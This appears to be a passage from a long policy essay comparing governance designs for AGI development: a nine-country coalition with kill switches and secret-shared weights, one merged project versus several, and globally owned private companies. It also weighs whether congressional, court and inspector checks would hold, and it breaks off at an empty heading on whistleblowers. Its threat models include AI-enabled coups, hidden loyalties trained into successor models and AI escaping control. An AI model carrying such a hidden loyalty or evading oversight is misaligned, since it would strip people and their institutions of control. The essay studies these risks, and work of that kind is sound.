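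In MacAskill's own plan, the American president can make ordinary decisions alone, so the danger for those stays at 20 percent, the chance that the president is a would-be autocrat. A major decision also needs the support of at least five of the eight partners. The chance that five or more of them are would-be autocrats is about 1 percent, so the chance that they and the president all are is about 0.2 percent, a hundredth of the danger for ordinary decisions. But this calculation treats the leaders as independent, and authoritarian politics tends to spread across borders. A prime minister who doesn't want to be a dictator might also go along with one in return for military protection or a trade deal.

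### Kill switches and split weights

Votes restrain a member only if it accepts the result. To guard against the United States seizing the data centers once AGI exists, MacAskill proposes kill switches in the data centers and encryption that divides control of the weights among the founders, though his draft treaty includes neither.

The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to the kill switches. MacAskill does not specify whether one leader could use them without the others. If one could, a Dutch prime minister who learned that American troops had surrounded a site could shut it down immediately. But any of the nine could also stop the project by mistake, out of spite or under blackmail. If each had a 5 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 37 percent. Requiring several leaders to agree would make unjustified shutdowns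 less likely, but the United States could then hold off a shutdown by delaying only a few leaders. A treaty could let any founder order a pause of a few days, and require several to extend it.

In a note to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States might plausibly reject the switches. He suggests a milder version, credited to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy its own if it thought others were breaking the agreement. This version would let one country act alone. However, if the founders owned all the chips in proportion to their shares, the eight partners would together have 22 percent. Destroying these would slow the project, but the United States would still have the rest.

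A switch also could not stop officials from running copied weights on computers outside the project, so the partners would have to act before the weights were copied. About three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity is American, according to the Blueprint, and most of it would be outside the project.

The encryption is meant to prevent this by requiring six of the nine founders to agree before anyone could unlock the weights. MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method from 1979 that can split the key to an encrypted file. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The line *y* = 7 + 3*x* meets the vertical axis at 7, and each person gets one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two people can draw the line through their points and see that it meets the axis at 7. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because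 lines through a single point can meet the axis anywhere. To require six people out of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

The United States could veto any vote, but under this arrangement six of its partners could unlock the weights without it if they had the encrypted file. Since half of the data centers would be on their territory, they could try to continue the project alone, which might deter a seizure better than the switches would. But if four founders lost or destroyed their parts of the key, nobody could ever open the file.

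The method protects weights in storage, but chips need them in usable form to train or run a model, and whoever controls the building might then be able to copy them. Special hardware can keep data encrypted until it is inside the chip, but American companies design most AI chips, so the partners would have to trust the country they were guarding against. MacAskill proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible".

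Even if the encryption held, the United States could rebuild the model. It would have half the project's data centers and, most likely, the company that built the model, whose researchers would know which methods had worked. A second training run might take months, which would give the partners time to protest, withhold chip-making machines or start negotiating. But if an intelligence explosion had begun, those months could give a decisive advantage to whoever had kept a working model, so the partners would need to be able to unlock and run their own.

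More members also mean more places where spies could steal the technology. A reader of Forethought's earlier paper on Intelsat doubted that any multilateral project could stop the technology from spreading, and thought this alone might rule one out. Intelsat gave its members all the technical data, whereas MacAskill would give the founders only encrypted pieces. A country with a share in the project also has less reason to steal from it. MacAskill's plan still requires security that can withstand a hostile state's hackers at sites in several countries, and Gladstone presumes that spies have already penetrated the American labs.

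### What would bring the members in

MacAskill thinks the United States might join because it would largely control a monopoly that its partners would help pay for. The United States would also get first claim on scarce chips, and the project could persuade TSMC and ASML to expand production. Foreign researchers might refuse to help one country become dominant but agree to work for a coalition. So might some Americans, particularly if they disliked the president.

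The argument for sharing the cost is weaker than it looks. MacAskill says that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the countries in good standing received their 10 percent for free, the United States would pay 52 of every 90 dollars, or about $580 billion for that one run. Private investors now pay for American frontier AI, so sharing the cost would appeal only to a government that had already decided to take over the funding.

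The partners could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines, supply China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, close their markets or build a rival "Airbus for AGI". MacAskill also lists cyberattacks and war. He grants that many of these threats are far outside what governments would consider now, but expects governments to act differently if they believed AGI was close and could leave them powerless. He thinks the threats may not have to be very credible, because the plan asks the United States to give up so little. By the same logic, the partners wouldn't gain very much.

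Since MacAskill published his plan, a US order has shown the partners how much they depend on the United States. The June order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two best models. Anthropic complied by disabling the models for everyone, and called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The affected countries included Canada, Germany, Britain and Japan, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington, according to *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026). All four are founders in MacAskill's plan, under which they could together block a major decision. Britain asked for an exemption, and *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) quotes Washington's answer as "zero chance".

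The German policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the administration issued the order because it was worried about cybersecurity at home, chose export controls because they were quick, and did not seriously consider the effect abroad. This gives the partners a better reason to want votes in an American project than any hostile act would, since they now have no way to make Washington consider them. But it also shows how an American government might treat a treaty. A project that hired Anthropic would depend on a company that has to obey American orders, and an official in a hurry could use the same law again.

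Leicht estimates that the partners' main alternative, a frontier project without the United States, would cost about $500 billion over four years, with more than half going to some three million advanced chips and the data centers to hold them. Leicht expects the European Union, Canada and Australia to be the likeliest members, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they rely on American security guarantees. Leicht invites readers to take the essay either as a real plan or as proof that nobody will do it. For MacAskill's purposes, the "Airbus for AGI" is therefore a weak threat, since three of his eight partners might not help carry it out.

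Washington could also divide the partners after they joined the project. Leicht worries that it would offer one ally large data center investments and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving a rival coalition. In MacAskill's project, winning over five governments with similar offers would meet the founders' test for a major decision. The United States might still need votes from elsewhere, since it could be 14.7 points short and all eight partners together have only 15. MacAskill proposes that the smaller democracies form a bloc before approaching the United States, as European countries did when negotiating Intelsat. That would help them get better terms, but they would have to keep the bloc together afterward.

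### The countries left out

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, 9 percent of humanity. MacAskill calls this membership unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world. He defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to leaving every decision to one country, because he does not think the United States would accept less influence than this plan gives it. A United Nations project would have more legitimacy but would probably stall in the Security Council.

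Under the plan in Forethought's note, the nine founders together would hold 67 percent of the votes. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the note mistakenly gave that share to the Five Eyes alone and called the plan a "permanent world dictatorship by Five Eyes." The Five Eyes also could not make a major decision alone, since that would take six founders. But a milder form of the complaint holds, because the founders could ignore everyone else as long as they agreed among themselves. Even if China bought the entire 23 percent and every country in good standing voted with it, they would have 33 percent of the votes, just short of the third needed to block anything.

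The same reader did not see why other countries would accept this, citing Europe's wariness after the American dispute over Greenland and Latin America's experience of American intervention. Even among close allies, the choice of who gets a founder's vote is hard to justify. France has nuclear weapons and helped found the European AI laboratory EFAI, yet it would not get a founder's vote, while New Zealand would.

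MacAskill hopes China will join or at least stay in good standing, but does not propose it as a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse. A country in good standing would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, and promises that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty or deny it a fair part of any newly valuable resources. Countries that kept training their own frontier models would lose all AI-related trade.

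The offer is more generous than anything in Baruch's 1946 plan, but its steps come in a similar order. China would give up frontier training first and then rely on promises from a project with a growing lead. It would have no vote on whether the members had kept those promises unless it bought shares, which could give it at most 23 percent of the votes. The reserved shares would not help much. If nearly every country qualified, India would get about 0.9 percent and China slightly less. Since Chinese companies are only months behind, China would be giving up much more than the Soviet Union would have in 1946, when it had no bomb.

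### The risk of a world government

MacAskill and Hadshar favor a coalition partly because they think the first developer of AGI might end up governing the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* lists what a project might do soon after developing superintelligence. It could automate nearly all of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. It would hand power back only if it chose to. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the list is speculative.

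MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely of the possible developers to reach that position, because its own government could see what was happening and take it over. Nobody could take over a government in this way, though other countries might threaten war or withhold chip equipment until it shared the weights. Such threats would be less likely to work against a coalition, which would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would face fewer potential enemies. A coalition therefore protects its members from one another but leaves everyone else with less protection. MacAskill and Hadshar think this is worth it because they fear an autocracy most, but the tradeoff is good only if the rules inside the project work, and the plan has no such rules for ordinary decisions.

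If the project became a government, its voting system could matter for a long time. MacAskill and Hadshar want countries to have fixed shares of the vote. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens or by using artificial wombs and robots to raise children. One vote per country would give each person in about a hundred small countries at least a hundred times the voting power of an American. They concede that fixed shares could become very unfair over time, which is one reason to make the first arrangement temporary.

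The draft treaty would replace the interim arrangement no later than five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first. It doesn't specify who appoints the expert committee that may have to decide when AGI has arrived, or what happens if the members can't agree on new terms. In an intelligence explosion, the partners could lose all their leverage within those five years, so they would do better to settle the later shares in advance.

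The two cite a survey of 24 countries to support a coalition of democracies over a global one. In it, 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31 percent in the countries likely to join the project. The survey is limited evidence about how these countries' governments would vote on a board, and even 31 percent is not reassuring.

Some commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum question whether democratic governments would be safe owners at all. One, using the name Ebenezer Dukakis, points out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. Voters might treat national elections as contests for control of the world project, and the same faction could win in several countries at once. The commenter would rather design global governance to survive as many simultaneous failures as possible.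 The possibility of one faction winning in several countries is a serious problem for the 20 percent model, which depends on the partners failing separately.

Another commenter, damc4, expects any government with working control of AGI to serve a few of the people in it, because democracy has never been tested when officials could take so much power so quickly. The commenter would train AI across many small computers with many owners, but no one has shown that this could keep pace with a large data center. MacAskill and Hadshar concede part of this objection in a footnote, which says that governments have fewer checks on them than companies do. A LessWrong reader defends shared control, arguing that one company might pull ahead of the rest, and that even if several stayed level, their chief executives would be more of a clique than the heads of nine governments. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global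 Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes spreading control by letting investors around the world buy shares in private developers.

MacAskill has become more doubtful of the plan since he first wrote it. He was already worried about slow and bad decisions, the concentration of power, and how unusual such a regime would be, and he was unsure that it would be better than well-regulated private development. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that companies would work out how to make AI do what people intend because their customers demand it. If he is right on both points, the world would need neither a monopoly nor the breathing space the project was meant to provide. The project would then matter less, though the United States would still have 52 percent of its votes.

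## One project or several

MacAskill is unsure whether his coalition would be better than well-regulated private companies, and the same doubt applies to every centralized project. A merger would give one organization the models, researchers and chips now split among rivals. It could end a race that tempts them all to take risks, but it could also leave nobody outside the organization able to resist the people in charge.

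In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought compared having one project with having several. They consider only Western development, which in practice means American, and they call it centralized when one project does all the large training runs, even if other companies adapt and sell its models. They find it very unclear whether merging the projects would be good, but their best guess is that it would be bad, because the concentration of power would probably outweigh any gains in safety and security.

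### Racing between Western developers

A company that expects a rival to release a similar model next month has a reason to shorten its safety tests. OpenAI acknowledged this pressure in April 2025, when it revised its safety rules so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A single project would not face this pressure from Western rivals.

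Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit is real but smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can race each other, as the US nuclear program encouraged in 1952 by opening a second weapons laboratory at Livermore to compete with Los Alamos. Competing companies also have some reasons to be careful. They look for flaws in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and can win customers with safer products if customers can tell the difference. Customers soon notice that a model invents facts, but would probably never notice a hidden loyalty or a disastrous failure that happens once in a million uses.

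They compare a single project with several regulated companies, and they think regulation could control the worst of the racing. The American record gives this mixed support. Biden's reporting rules lasted less than fifteen months, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market with one order. The government can clearly restrain developers without merging them, but it has not yet done so under public safety standards that apply equally to all of them.

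Another argument for a single project, which applies even without a race, is that each additional developer adds another chance of something going badly wrong. If each of five independent developers had a 5 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23 percent. Developers that use similar methods would tend to fail together, which brings the figure back toward 5 percent. The argument also assumes that one failure is enough for catastrophe. People who believe this have good reason to want as few developers as possible, but if other developers' systems could help contain an escaped one, as Bengio hopes, having several developers offers some protection.

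### Racing with China

The larger the American lead over China, the less the United States needs to hurry. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that speeding up American development could reduce racing if the country used its larger lead to go slowly later. The most valuable time for a pause would be between human-level AI and superintelligence. Merging the companies would pool their chips, which Epoch AI thinks would bring progress forward by about a year. That would be a large addition to a lead of about four months.

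Several things could cancel the gain. China might merge its own developers in response. It has far fewer AI chips than the United States but spreads them among dozens of companies, so pooling them could enlarge its biggest training run by a greater multiple than pooling American chips would. The American project might be more bureaucratic than separate companies and try fewer ideas. China might also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

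Even a project with a comfortable lead might not pause, because a president who had justified the merger as a race against China would find it hard to stop. The Manhattan Project continued after its original reason disappeared. The United States built the bomb largely because it feared Germany would build one first, and by the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was far from building one. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left Los Alamos because of this finding.

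Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect unclear, but their best guess is that a merger would intensify the race. They could be wrong if China lacked the chips to respond, or if the American merger went unusually smoothly.

### Theft

One project would have fewer security systems that an intruder could breach, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money and closer access to the government's security experts. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that a single project would be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it harder and earlier, before its defenses were ready. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could have more of them than all the separate companies combined.

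The government could instead require several companies to have strong security, or provide it for them. Critics reply that a thief only has to succeed once. If each of five companies had a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 percent, so a merged project would be less likely to suffer a theft unless its own risk was above 41 percent. But a thief who stole from the company with the weakest security might get a less capable model, while one who stole from the merged project would get the best in the country.

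Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to do more to stop terrorists and small states from stealing model weights than to stop China. Tighter security would defeat weaker thieves, but China has the skill to keep trying and would have more reason to. They admit they are not security experts and list security among the reasons their conclusion could be wrong. If the government could protect one site properly but not five, that would be a strong argument for merging.

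### Who could resist a seizure of power

Past coups needed the cooperation of many people. The attempt by Soviet hardliners to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because military units would not attack the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse. A small group that controlled the best systems would then need far fewer people to cooperate.

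If that happened, much would depend on whether anyone else had comparable AI. Rival developers could expose the plot, and their systems could help the rest of the government resist it. Suppose each rival had an even chance of noticing an attempt and raising the alarm. The chance that at least one did so would be zero with one project, because there would be no rivals, 75 percent with three projects, and 94 percent with five. By this crude measure, going from one project to three matters much more than going from three to five. The calculation assumes that the rivals are independent of each other and nearly as advanced as the leader.

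Besides the risk of a coup, Hadshar and Davidson worry that a project with no competitors could withhold systems far more capable than today's. Everyone else would then have less power to improve their own lives, and fewer people would have a say in what kind of future the technology brings.

They do suggest ways to limit a single project. The law could stop it from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in media companies. The project could also be limited to the main training stage and the safety tests, then required to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. This would keep one organization in charge of the largest training runs without letting it choose what the public can buy. But much of the progress now comes from work after the main training. If the companies did that work, they could race each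 other to improve the models, and if the project did it, the project would have the best systems to itself for a while.

### Whether the developers would merge anyway

Some people support a well-designed merger now because they expect a bad one later. Hadshar and Davidson accept that an early, careful merger would be better than a late, hasty one, but they do not think a merger is inevitable.

The argument from cost is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Hadshar and Davidson answer that a second developer has a reason to enter whenever revenue is more than double the cost of training, since both could then cover their costs. If training cost $100 billion and customers would pay $250 billion, two developers would take in $125 billion each. But competition lowers prices, and if it cut total revenue to $180 billion, each would take in only $90 billion and lose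 money. Revenue before competition would therefore have to be well above double the cost. Rising costs may leave two or three developers, and antitrust law would make it difficult for them to merge without the government's permission.

Another argument is that whichever developer first automates AI research will pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Hadshar and Davidson take this very seriously, but think governments could prevent it by supervising the leader closely and making it share some of its technology. They also reject the idea that national security makes a government project inevitable, since the Pentagon buys its fighter jets from private contractors. Events in 2026 support their view so far, since officials gained a say over new models without merging the companies.

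### The case for one public project

The people who run AI companies are not accountable to the public either. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that a handful of private companies are starting to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. Konwinski proposes a well-funded research commons, but others conclude that if someone must have this much power, it should be an elected government.

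MacAskill and Hadshar make this argument for a world in which the first AGI project becomes a kind of world government. Corporate governance was never meant to control political power, and nobody has tested it in that role. If a company's AI obeyed the chief executive, the result would probably be autocracy. If it obeyed the company as a whole, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or, once AGI existed, ignore it. Even if the board kept control, it would answer to the largest shareholders, who are a small fraction of society.

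Something similar happened on a small scale in November 2023, when OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman but could not enforce the decision. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors objected, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were on their way out.

A public project would have legal duties that companies do not. The Bill of Rights restrains the government, so a citizen can sue an agency for an unreasonable search or for punishing an opinion, but usually cannot bring the same claim against a company. Agencies also have to answer requests for public records, and inspectors general and congressional committees oversee them. Voters can remove the president. These duties are much less effective in a secret program, where the records are classified, than in ordinary government. They are also weakest for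 the president. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a former president cannot be prosecuted for using the office's core constitutional powers, whereas a company's chief executive who ordered a crime could go to prison.

A single project might also be safer. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of one project "getting there first", concedes that high safety standards may be harder to maintain with many developers. This advantage matters more if the technology is very dangerous. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from AI escaping human control below 10 percent, which is lower than many people's estimates.

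Whether a merger is worthwhile depends partly on how likely loss of control is without one. Suppose, for illustration, that a merger would cut that chance by a quarter but add five percentage points to the chance that a few people seize power permanently. If the two disasters are equally bad, the merger is the worse choice when the chance of losing control is 8 percent, because it removes only two points of that risk. At 40 percent, it removes ten points and is the better choice. Two people who agree on a merger's effects could therefore disagree about whether to merge because they estimate the chance of losing control differently.

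### Private companies with owners everywhere

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AI development to private companies and spread their ownership across the world. He calls this model, Open Global Investment, "basically the status quo", because anyone can already buy shares in Alphabet or Nvidia. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 brought the world a little closer to this model.

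In the full version, people and governments everywhere, including rivals such as China, could buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, with any one country limited to perhaps 20 percent. The host government would set safety rules, and could block a product or halt development. In return it would promise not to nationalize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. That promise would rule out anything like the Sanders bill. The model would work with one company or several, and Bostrom does not take a side. If there were only one, the government might waive antitrust law and help it buy its competitors.

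Bostrom relies on property law because courts and investors have tested it for centuries, unlike any new treaty. Wealthy and influential people in many countries would own shares, giving them a personal reason to resist a seizure by the state. The company could keep some data centers abroad. It could also give a group of countries keys for sending regular signed messages to its American data centers, which would stop working if too few arrived. With twelve countries and a minimum of five messages, any eight could shut the data centers down by staying silent, but no single country could.

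| | Open Global Investment | Manhattan-style project | CERN for AGI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can own a share? | Anyone who can buy stock | The host government | Member states | Member states, by investment |
| Who pays? | Mostly private investors | Taxpayers | Members' taxpayers | Members' governments |
| Who must agree to a release? | The company and the host government | The host government | The members | The members, by weighted vote |
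| Weakness Bostrom names | Rival states may still build their own | Excludes about 96% of humanity | Slow, and hard to protect from spies | Slow, and a strain on many governments' budgets |

None of the four designs would stop competitors by itself. The original Intelsat, for example, did not stop the Soviet Union from setting up its own satellite network, Intersputnik. Bostrom grants that an Intelsat for AGI might seem more legitimate than a company, and that other countries would prefer it because most tax on an American company's profits goes to the United States.

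His best argument is in the second-to-last row. A government project needs only the government's approval, whereas a private company and its host government can each refuse. Both did so in 2026, when Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms and the Commerce Department withdrew Anthropic's models. But two vetoes give no protection if the company and the president want the same thing.

Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans shared a national project equally and foreigners had nothing, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership. That comparison works for money, but votes could be distributed differently because Bostrom's model allows several classes of shares. In the paper's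 illustration, the top class has 1,000 votes per share and the bottom class has one. If founders held 1 percent of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held bottom-class shares, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes.

### What Bostrom's critics object to

The model depends heavily on the host government keeping its word. A LessWrong reader thought that President Trump had made American guarantees worthless to foreign governments. Bostrom replied that investors still buy American bonds, so they must trust American financial commitments even if they doubt others. This is reasonable for money, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1931 that the Constitution entitles friendly foreigners to compensation when the government takes their property. But foreign governments would also want access to AGI and some influence over it, and compensation gives them neither. In June 2026,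 a foreign shareholder could have kept a stake in Anthropic while losing access to its best models. Congress can also repeal any promise an earlier Congress made by law.

The other large objection is that shareholding would be unequal, and people without savings would have no votes. Bostrom answers that a poor person in a poor country would have even less influence over an American government project, and that governments, charities and pension funds could buy shares on people's behalf. Another reader called wealth a "terrifyingly arbitrary" way to choose who controls such a powerful technology, and feared that an arrangement meant to be temporary would make its owners too strong to replace.

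Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, objects to rewarding the people who started the race. Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion, out of concern about the risks of its work. Investors valued it at nearly a thousand times as much by June 2026. Bostrom thinks it would be wrong to punish people retroactively for investing under the existing rules, but would accept higher, non-confiscatory taxes on the very largest fortunes.

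Wide ownership also does little to restrain managers. One commenter worried that insiders could shape an AI to benefit themselves over other people, including their own shareholders, and Bostrom replied that officials misuse their positions too. But the more widely a company's shares are spread, the less any one owner can do about its managers, a problem economists have studied since the 1930s. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, a 2025 summary that rests partly on its writers' own judgment, rates power as less concentrated under a single company with investors everywhere than under today's several competing companies. This rating is hard to accept, because although the profits would be more widely spread, one management team, under little restraint from shareholders, would control the technology.

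Bostrom concedes that the model does not help anyone who wants to stop AGI altogether. It would probably also make a pause harder, since millions of shareholders would lose money if one happened.

### One developer a year ahead

If one American company were a year ahead of everyone else, a merger would do little to reduce competition, because the other companies could not match the leader's systems. It would also do little for safety, since the leader could already spend months on testing without losing its lead. Nationalizing the leader would mainly transfer its power from a chief executive to a president. It would also leave no outside body strong enough to restrain the company, because the government would be running it.

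Keeping the two apart and supervising the company closely looks better. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that outsiders oversee how a leader in this position trains and uses its AI. The leader would also have to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms).

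That last rule is less strict than it sounds. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a tenfold gap is a lead of about eleven months. The leader could keep nearly all of its lead. A threefold gap would leave it a little over five months, but it would have to sell weights that were more dangerous if stolen. During an intelligence explosion, the same rule would allow a much shorter lead. If effective compute grew a thousandfold in a year, a tenfold gap would be a lead of only four months, though rivals might still find that too long.

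### Five developers within a month of each other

If five American companies are within a month of each other, none of them can keep a powerful system to itself for long, and each has four rivals able to expose it. A merger in this case would destroy the most protection against a seizure of power. Racing is also most dangerous in this case, because a company that stopped for two months to test a model would fall from first place to last.

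The government could order all five companies to wait two months, which would not change who is ahead. The companies could not safely agree to this among themselves, because an agreement between competitors to delay their products could violate antitrust law. But a two-month wait would use up about half of a four-month lead over China, and officials might refuse to order it. A merged project could try to win the time back by pooling the companies' chips. A merger adds little if the government can impose a common wait, but otherwise it may be the only way to get one, though it would eliminate four independent rivals. Reducing the five to two or three would be a compromise, with fewer rivals to check one another's power but also fewer companies to watch.

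A president refused by one of five companies could turn to another, as the Pentagon turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused its terms. If each company independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing an improper request, the chance that all five would refuse would be 33 percent. But the companies that refused would still have systems at most a month behind those of the company that agreed, and could offer them to Congress, the courts and anyone else trying to stop the president.

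## Whether the checks would hold

With a single project, Congress and the courts would have no rival company to turn to for help. They would have to rely on their ordinary powers, which may work less well against an AI project than against other parts of government. Legislators could not object to activities they did not know about. AI could take over the work of officials and soldiers who might refuse an illegal order, and a project with a long lead could act before anyone had time to respond.

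### Secrecy

Intelligence oversight is the closest precedent, because Congress designed it to let a few legislators watch programs kept secret from the public. *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (Cumming, 2011) describes a 1980 law under which a president can limit advance notice of an especially sensitive covert action to eight members of Congress. This "Gang of Eight" consists of the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. In 1944, officials briefed a similar number of legislators on the Manhattan Project.

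A president who gives no advance notice must report "in a timely fashion". Congress usually takes this to mean two days, but presidents have waited longer, according to the Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?*. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan approved arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. Congress learned of the sales from press reports that November.

Even a prompt briefing may achieve little. In October 2001 President George W. Bush let the National Security Agency intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without the warrants that a 1978 law required. Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few legislators who knew, wrote to the vice president in July 2003 that he could not evaluate the program because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and the secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff. The program continued. Dennis Blair, who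 became director of national intelligence in 2009, told senators that neither this program nor the CIA's detention program was a covert action, so the limit on briefings should never have applied, Secrecy News reported.

Congress tightened the rules in 2010 but kept the Gang of Eight exception, according to the Congressional Research Service. A president must now inform the full intelligence committees within 180 days or give reasons for continuing to exclude them. Those 180 days are longer than the current American lead over China in AI. An AI project might not fall under these rules. If the Pentagon ran it as one of its most sensitive weapons programs, the defense secretary could brief only the senior members of four committees, again eight people.

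Secrecy hampers courts too. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law by 5 votes to 4, because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their calls. A few months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, and in 2015 a federal appeals court found that program illegal.

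The courts acted only after a leak. The press was also slow. The New York Times held its story on Bush's program for about a year at the White House's request, and published it four years after the program began. A national AI project would be too big to hide, but its managers could still conceal what they asked the models to do.

### People who could refuse

Bush's program did meet resistance inside the government. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify that it was legal, and the White House renewed it without him. Comey and other senior officials, including the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, and within days Bush agreed to change the program. A few officials who knew the details had achieved more than the legislators had in over two years.

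Refusal works as a check only if enough people refuse. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian would not lead his army into Beijing to enforce martial law against protesters. Other officers led the troops there, and a military court later imprisoned Xu.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system that works as efficiently as a human brain. None of the copies would resign unless developers had trained the system to object. Forethought thinks that such a workforce could come about without any plot. For example, a company might replace its senior engineers with AI that follows every legal instruction. Some engineers might ask for ethical limits as well, but managers might reject these as bad for productivity. The system would then help with anything legal, which may include building a hidden loyalty into its successor.

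How soon this matters depends on the task. Forethought's scenarios require AI far more capable than today's. A leader would need soldiers until robots could replace them, but surveillance needs only software. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million, and any of them could have leaked or refused. AI that could read messages and draft charges would make most of those people unnecessary long before robots could replace soldiers.

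### Speed

The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman 55 days after he seized the steel mills. Forethought expects advanced AI to do a month's to a year's worth of thinking in a day, which would be about four and a half to 55 years' worth in 55 days. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt itself to superintelligence.

A project that designed a weapon in a day would still need a factory to build it. The worry that the checks would fail is strongest for work done entirely in software, such as training a new model or breaking into a rival's computers.

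Speed also favors the executive branch, which can act alone, as the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. Congress can act quickly too, but in an emergency it tends to give the president more power. It authorized military force three days after the September 11 attacks, and presidents of both parties relied on that law for many years.

A legislature that acts slowly can keep some control over a project by making its authorization expire. The law behind the NSA's bulk collection of phone records lapsed on June 1, 2015, and a day later Congress passed a replacement that ended bulk collection. If an AI project needed a new vote every six months to continue large training runs, delay in Congress would stop the runs instead of helping the project. But a president would say that any lapse helped China, and nervous legislators might renew the authorization with little scrutiny.

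### Committees and inspectors

Forethought wants legislative committees and courts, and ideally allied governments, to oversee any centralized project. Its proposals include technical staff for the legislature and access for several members of every major party. Rockefeller's letter shows why the staff matter, but they would also need somewhere to work the project did not control. From 2009, Senate staff investigating the CIA's detention program used computers the agency had set up for them. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched those computers. The director apologized, and the Justice Department brought no charges.

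The inspector general's finding supports having inspectors inside an agency, but a president can remove them. In 2019 Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, told Congress about a complaint concerning President Trump, and Trump dismissed him in April 2020. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. A judge later ruled the dismissals illegal because Trump had not given Congress the required notice, but did not reinstate the inspectors.

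An inspector who worked for Congress would be safer from dismissal by the president. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, which probably rules out giving such an inspector a binding veto over training runs. Since the Court's 2026 decision in Trump v. Slaughter, a president can probably dismiss most officials who could hold that veto. An American inspector might therefore be independent of the president or able to stop the project, but not both. Congress could partly get around this by making the project's funding depend on the inspector's report.

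Private evaluators are another possible check. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised independent evaluators continuous access to the company's systems, much like an employee has, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise within hours. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, object that evaluators who are hired by the labs and apply the labs' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. A national project that hired its own evaluators would have the same problem.

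### Whistleblowers

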